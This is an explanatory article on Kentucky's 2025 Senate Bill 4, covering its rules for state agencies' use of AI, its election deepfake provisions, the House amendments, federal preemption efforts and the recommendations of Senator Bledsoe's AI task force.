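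Bledsoe introduced the bill on February 18, 2025, with Brandon Storm as co-sponsor. The session was already in its second month, so the low bill number suggests that Senate leaders had reserved it. Bray's matching bill reached a House committee on February 26 and went no further, according to the Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 672* (2025). Legislators needed only one of the two bills and used Bledsoe's.

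The Kentucky General Assembly's *Senate Bill 4* (2025) records these steps:

- **February 26:** The Senate State and Local Government Committee, of which Bledsoe was a member, approved the bill.
- **February 28:** The Senate passed it 30–3.
- **March 12:** The House committee on small business and information technology approved a rewritten version.
- **March 13:** The House passed that version 86–10, and the Senate accepted it the same day, 33–4.
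- **March 24:** Governor Beshear signed it, and it took effect immediately.

### Rules for state agencies

The law puts the Commonwealth Office of Technology in charge of standards for buying, using and reviewing generative and high-risk AI systems. Generative systems produce text, images, audio or video. High-risk systems are a "substantial factor" in consequential decisions, which have a legal or similarly significant effect on the services, costs or terms that a citizen or business receives. The enacted text, the Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to protection of information and declaring an emergency*, excludes from the high-risk category software that only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for such a decision.

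The office must also create an AI Governance Committee, though the law does not specify its members. The committee writes policies that follow ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI. It keeps a registry of generative and high-risk systems and designs the process for approving new uses.

An agency must have a risk management program before it uses a high-risk system to make a consequential decision. The program must name the people responsible and document any potential bias. Agencies must tell the public when they use AI to make or inform a decision, or to produce information the public can see. When an AI system makes a decision about a citizen, the agency must also explain the system's role and how much people were involved, and offer a way to appeal. Agencies do not have to disclose trade secrets or details that would create a security risk.

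By December 1 each year, the office must send legislators the registry and a record of the applications it received, with its reasons for approving or rejecting them. Legislators can use these to check on agencies, but the law sets no penalty for an agency that breaks the rules.

Byte Back AI's legal newsletter article *Kentucky Enacts Far-Reaching Bill on State Use of AI* called Senate Bill 4 "perhaps the nation's strongest law" on a state's own use of AI. It noted that the law borrows from other laws, including Colorado's AI Act. Kentucky adopted Colorado's terms "developer" and "deployer" but applied them only to state bodies, so private companies have duties under this part of the law only if they sell to the state and take on those duties by contract.

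### What the House took out

The Senate-passed version of the *Act relating to protection of information and declaring an emergency* (2025) was stricter. It would have required the head of the technology office to approve or reject every request to use AI, and agencies to show that AI was the best solution after considering alternatives. It would have barred agencies from using unexplainable AI in any decision and required them to assess each high-risk system's impact before first using it for a consequential decision. People would have had to check every output of generative and high-risk systems for bias and errors.

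The House removed or softened all of these requirements. The amount of human review now depends on the use and its risk, and the governance committee decides how approval works. The House also added the exemption for trade secrets and moved the deadline for detailed regulations from July 1 to December 1, 2025. The legislature's official summary understates these changes, listing only new definitions, trade secrets and "technical changes." The caucus's February press release describes the Senate version, so it is also an unreliable guide to the law.

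No available source identifies who asked for these changes. Some made the law more practical, since staff could hardly check every sentence that a writing tool produced. Practicality is a weaker reason for dropping the impact assessments, because they applied only to systems that affect important decisions.

### One tool's path through the rules

Imagine that the state office handling unemployment claims wants software that reads each claim and recommends whether to pay it. Under the law, the request would go through roughly these steps:

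1. The office classifies the tool as high-risk, because its recommendation would be a substantial factor in whether someone receives benefits.
2. The office applies through the governance committee's approval process, and the application goes into a registry.
3. The head of the technology office documents how the tool will avoid unlawful discrimination, how it will benefit citizens, how much human oversight it needs, and what risks it poses to privacy and security.
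4. The unemployment office sets up a risk management program and looks for bias, for example against workers from certain industries or counties.
5. Once the tool is in use, the office tells claimants about it and lets them appeal.
6. The tool appears in the technology office's next annual report to legislators.

In practice, the request would now fail at the first step because the Commonwealth Office of Technology's *CIO-126* (2025), the AI policy in force since October 6, 2025, bars state agencies from using high-risk systems. The unemployment office could ask instead for a generative tool that only summarizes claims for its staff, which might count as preparatory work. But the policy also forbids staff to put nonpublic material into generative AI, so they could not give the tool claim files unless the technology office granted an exception.

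The unemployment office could more easily use AI to draft a general guide to benefits from published rules. An employee would have to check the draft and could not use it word for word, and the guide would need a disclaimer. The vendor would have to disclose every use of generative AI in its work.

The policy gives no reason for banning high-risk systems. The ban protects people from unfair automated decisions more simply than a risk program would, but it also rules out the careful use that the law was meant to allow. Other parts of the policy require human review and appeals when AI contributes to a consequential decision, so the technology office evidently expects AI to play some smaller role in such decisions.

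### How far the state has carried out the law

In June 2025, officials from the technology office told Bledsoe's second task force that the governance committee existed and expected to meet for the first time in July. The AI policy followed in October. It requires training for employees and requires each agency to have a set of procedures, which the technology office must approve.

There is little evidence for the rest. The regulations and the first annual report were due on December 1, 2025, and the second report on December 1, 2026, but no public copy of any of them is known. Without the registry, it is impossible to tell how many AI tools agencies use, how many requests the state has rejected or whether agencies consistently label AI output. The Kentucky General Assembly has since amended *Roles, duties, and permissible activities for Commonwealth Office of Technology*, the section of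 state law on the technology office's duties, but left the AI duties in place.

### A weaker remedy for election deepfakes

The election provisions began as a close relative of Bledsoe's 2024 bill and ended up narrower.

| | Senate Bill 131 (2024) | Senate Bill 4, Senate version | Senate Bill 4, enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes covered | Images, audio and video | Images, audio and video | Audio and video |
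| Who can sue | Candidates | Candidates and election officers | Candidates |
| Main remedies | Order to stop publication; damages | Order to stop publication; damages | Order to add a disclosure |
| Period covered | 30 days before a primary, 60 before a general election | 45 days before either | 45 days before either |
| Where the message appears | Almost any medium | Almost any medium | Electronic media and phone calls |

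The biggest change is the removal of damages. Bledsoe had told WUKY (2024) that candidates could "bring a case to court, take damages." Under the enacted law, a candidate who finds a fake recording of herself in an opponent's online ad can ask a judge to order a label on it. The judge may make the sponsor pay her legal fees, and a sponsor who ignores the order faces penalties under campaign finance law. She can still pursue other claims, such as defamation, if the facts support them. Independent expenditures remain exempt, so the law does not cover the outside groups that had worried Williams in 2024.

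The House also narrowed the definition of synthetic media. The Senate version covered fakes made with "generative adversarial network techniques or other digital technology," and the House deleted the last four words. In computer science, a generative adversarial network uses one neural network to create fakes and a second to try to detect them. Many newer generators work differently, so a sponsor could argue that the law does not cover them. But the law defines the term more loosely, to include models that use neural networks to "develop new data," so a court may include most AI generators. The law almost certainly does not cover fakes made with ordinary editing software.

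### The free speech objection

Williams and two other senators voted against the bill in February. He said he supported much of it but called the election sections an infringement of free speech. According to Louisville Public Media's *Kentucky Senate passes bill* (2025), he asked who would lose the right to communicate "a realistic but false image, audio or video." He worried about candidates and ordinary users of the social network X. He filed an amendment to delete both sections, but the Senate passed the bill without it, and he urged the House to fix or remove them.

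Bledsoe told the Senate that the bill "creates safeguards to ensure AI does not undermine election integrity." That explains the bill's purpose but does not answer the constitutional question. The bill's text better answers part of Williams's objection. A candidate can sue only the person or group that paid for a message, so someone who posts a fake on X without paying to promote it has little to fear. His concern about candidates is stronger, because the law restricts what their campaigns can publish without a label.

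In October 2024, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes because it probably violated the First Amendment. Kentucky's final law is easier to defend than the Senate version because a labeled message can still circulate. The House may have dropped damages and orders to stop publication with that in mind, though its reasons are not on record. A required label is still compelled speech, and a court could find it too burdensome for satire.

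### "AI is not spellcheck"

In arguing for the government rules, Bledsoe said that people should remain responsible for decisions. She told the Senate that AI "should never become a crutch" and should improve human decision making without replacing it. She also called the bill a first step, because legislators would struggle to keep up with the technology.

She returned to these themes in a February 2026 interview for the University of Kentucky's *Behind the Blue*. The university described the aim as leaving minor uses alone and setting guardrails for higher-risk tools that help make decisions. "AI is not spellcheck," she said, calling for more scrutiny of systems that generate new material or influence decisions. She was especially concerned about deceptive political content in the last days before an election.

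The law only partly follows that distinction. Its risk management rules apply to high-risk systems, as she described, but its disclosure rule covers AI-related capabilities used "in any process" to create an output. Read literally, that could include the spell checker in a state employee's word processor, which Bray had called a basic form of AI. The policy on state agencies repeats the problem by requiring a disclaimer every time AI is used, so disclaimers may become too common for people to notice.

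### Federal rules for private companies

Bledsoe wants Congress to set the rules for private companies. On the day the Senate passed her bill, Kentucky Senate Republicans quoted her asking for a federal framework that supported efficiency and innovation, "but most importantly safety of American citizens and their privacy."

In the spring of 2025, the US House included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in President Trump's main budget bill (WUKY, 2025). The US Senate's version would have tied limits on state AI laws to federal broadband money. Either version could have affected Senate Bill 4, but Jim Barnhart, the chief information officer at the Commonwealth Office of Technology, said it was "premature" to judge the impact, according to WUKY's *Kentucky AI work continues, despite uncertainty stemming from federal spending bill* (2025).

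Bledsoe's task force discussed the proposed ban on June 26. Kate Shanks of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce preferred one federal framework to a patchwork of state laws. She cited research that found inconsistent state privacy rules cost American businesses as much as $112 billion a year. Kentucky Senate Republicans' *Bledsoe Leads Kentucky AI Task Force Into Second Phase* (2025) quotes Bledsoe afterward as optimistic about AI and eager for Kentucky to lead, but doesn't quote her supporting or opposing the ban. Her earlier position didn't clearly put her on either side, because she, like the Chamber, wanted federal rules for business, and the ban would have stopped state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

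The US Senate voted 99–1 on July 1, 2025, to remove the ban. That December, Trump revived the effort with an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he asked advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. The draft was to exempt state governments' own purchase and use of AI, so most of Senate Bill 4 would have been safe, but not necessarily its election provisions.

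Congress had dozens of AI bills before it by September 2026, Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found members more willing to regulate, though not necessarily soon. Late that month, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) judged that Congress might pass, at most, a fairly weak measure on electricity costs before the midterms. As of early December 2026, no federal law is known to override Senate Bill 4, and the private-sector framework that Bledsoe requested does not exist.

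### The second AI Task Force

The 2025 task force grew out of another of Bledsoe's proposals, a resolution to create a Commonwealth Artificial Intelligence Consortium Task Force that would have developed AI projects and promoted AI literacy. It got as far as the Senate floor on March 11, according to the Kentucky General Assembly's *Senate Concurrent Resolution 142* (2025). On May 30 the LRC set up a task force to study the same issues, again with Bledsoe and Bray as co-chairs.

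The Artificial Intelligence Task Force's six monthly meetings covered topics well beyond government use of AI. *Report of the Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (Mays Bledsoe and Bray, 2025) summarizes the testimony in a memorandum dated November 13. The utilities LG&E and KU described about 8.5 gigawatts of potential new demand for electricity, and data centers made up two-thirds of the capacity requests. Researchers from the University of Kentucky asked for access to Medicaid data to identify patients at risk. Social workers warned that chatbots were not licensed therapists and that some minors had harmed themselves after talking to one.

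Businesses had a large share of the speaking time. In August, for example, the task force heard from the investment firm Founders Fund and from General Matter, a nuclear fuel company that the firm backs. Both argued, plausibly, that AI would need much more power, but both stood to gain from public support for nuclear energy.

The memorandum asks the General Assembly to explore ten actions:

- Strengthen the state's consumer data protection law as AI changes how companies collect data.
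- Consider changes to the AI policy for state agencies.
- Help state agencies, researchers and service providers share Medicaid data.
- Protect minors on social media.
- Work with professional boards on when and how their members should use AI.
- Create a work group of governments, schools, health care providers, industry and citizens.
- Give existing standing committees responsibility for AI.
- Set minimum requirements for where data centers can locate.
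- Plan for data centers' heavy use of water and power.
- Encourage Kentucky's members of Congress to work on national AI policies.

The last item covers likeness rights, consumer protection, retailers' use of personal data to set prices, and the cost to small businesses of differing state laws. It combines Bledsoe's request for federal rules with the Chamber's complaint about a patchwork of state laws. The task force still wanted Kentucky to act on minors and consumer data, so it did not propose leaving all regulation of private companies to Congress.

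Bledsoe and Bray described the recommendations as restatements of "compelling testimony," so they do not show that every member supported a detailed program. Thomas singled out the proposal on minors for praise, according to lexingtonky.news' *AI task force advances recommendations for legislative session*. The suggestion to revisit the policy for state agencies came only five weeks after the policy took effect, and the memorandum does not specify whether to loosen or tighten it.

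### Likeness rights and the 2026 session

Bledsoe's other AI-related bill of 2025 was Senate Bill 7, the Right of Publicity Act, which she introduced on the same day as Senate Bill 4. It would have given people property rights in images of their unclothed bodies and let them seek damages from anyone who used the images commercially without permission. In Kentucky Senate Republicans' *Bledsoe’s Right of Publicity Act Passes Senate* (2025), she said AI could "fabricate completely false images with terrifying accuracy."

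Three months earlier she had preferred to let courts shape the law on personal likeness. The bill was a limited exception to that approach, covering one especially harmful kind of image but not voices or ordinary photographs. The Kentucky Senate (2025) passed it 38–0 on March 5. The House received it the next day and took no further action, according to the Kentucky General Assembly's *Senate Bill 7* (2025).

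In October 2025 Bledsoe discussed the bill with the task force and encouraged members to study it before the 2026 session. She explained that the right to control one's likeness comes from state law, not federal law, and that states disagree on whether to treat it as property. But she was not the lead sponsor of a new version in the Senate. As of March 19, 2026, the Kentucky General Assembly lists her as lead sponsor of three Senate bills, which cover the Kentucky Horse Park, local occupational taxes and municipal financial reports. Other legislators took up AI that year. Their bills included the Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 318* (2026), a broader likeness bill that stalled in committee.

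Bledsoe begins her second term in January 2027, with no known announcement of an AI post for her. If the legislature follows the task force's advice and assigns AI policy to its standing committees, she would need a new appointment to keep the formal role the task forces gave her.
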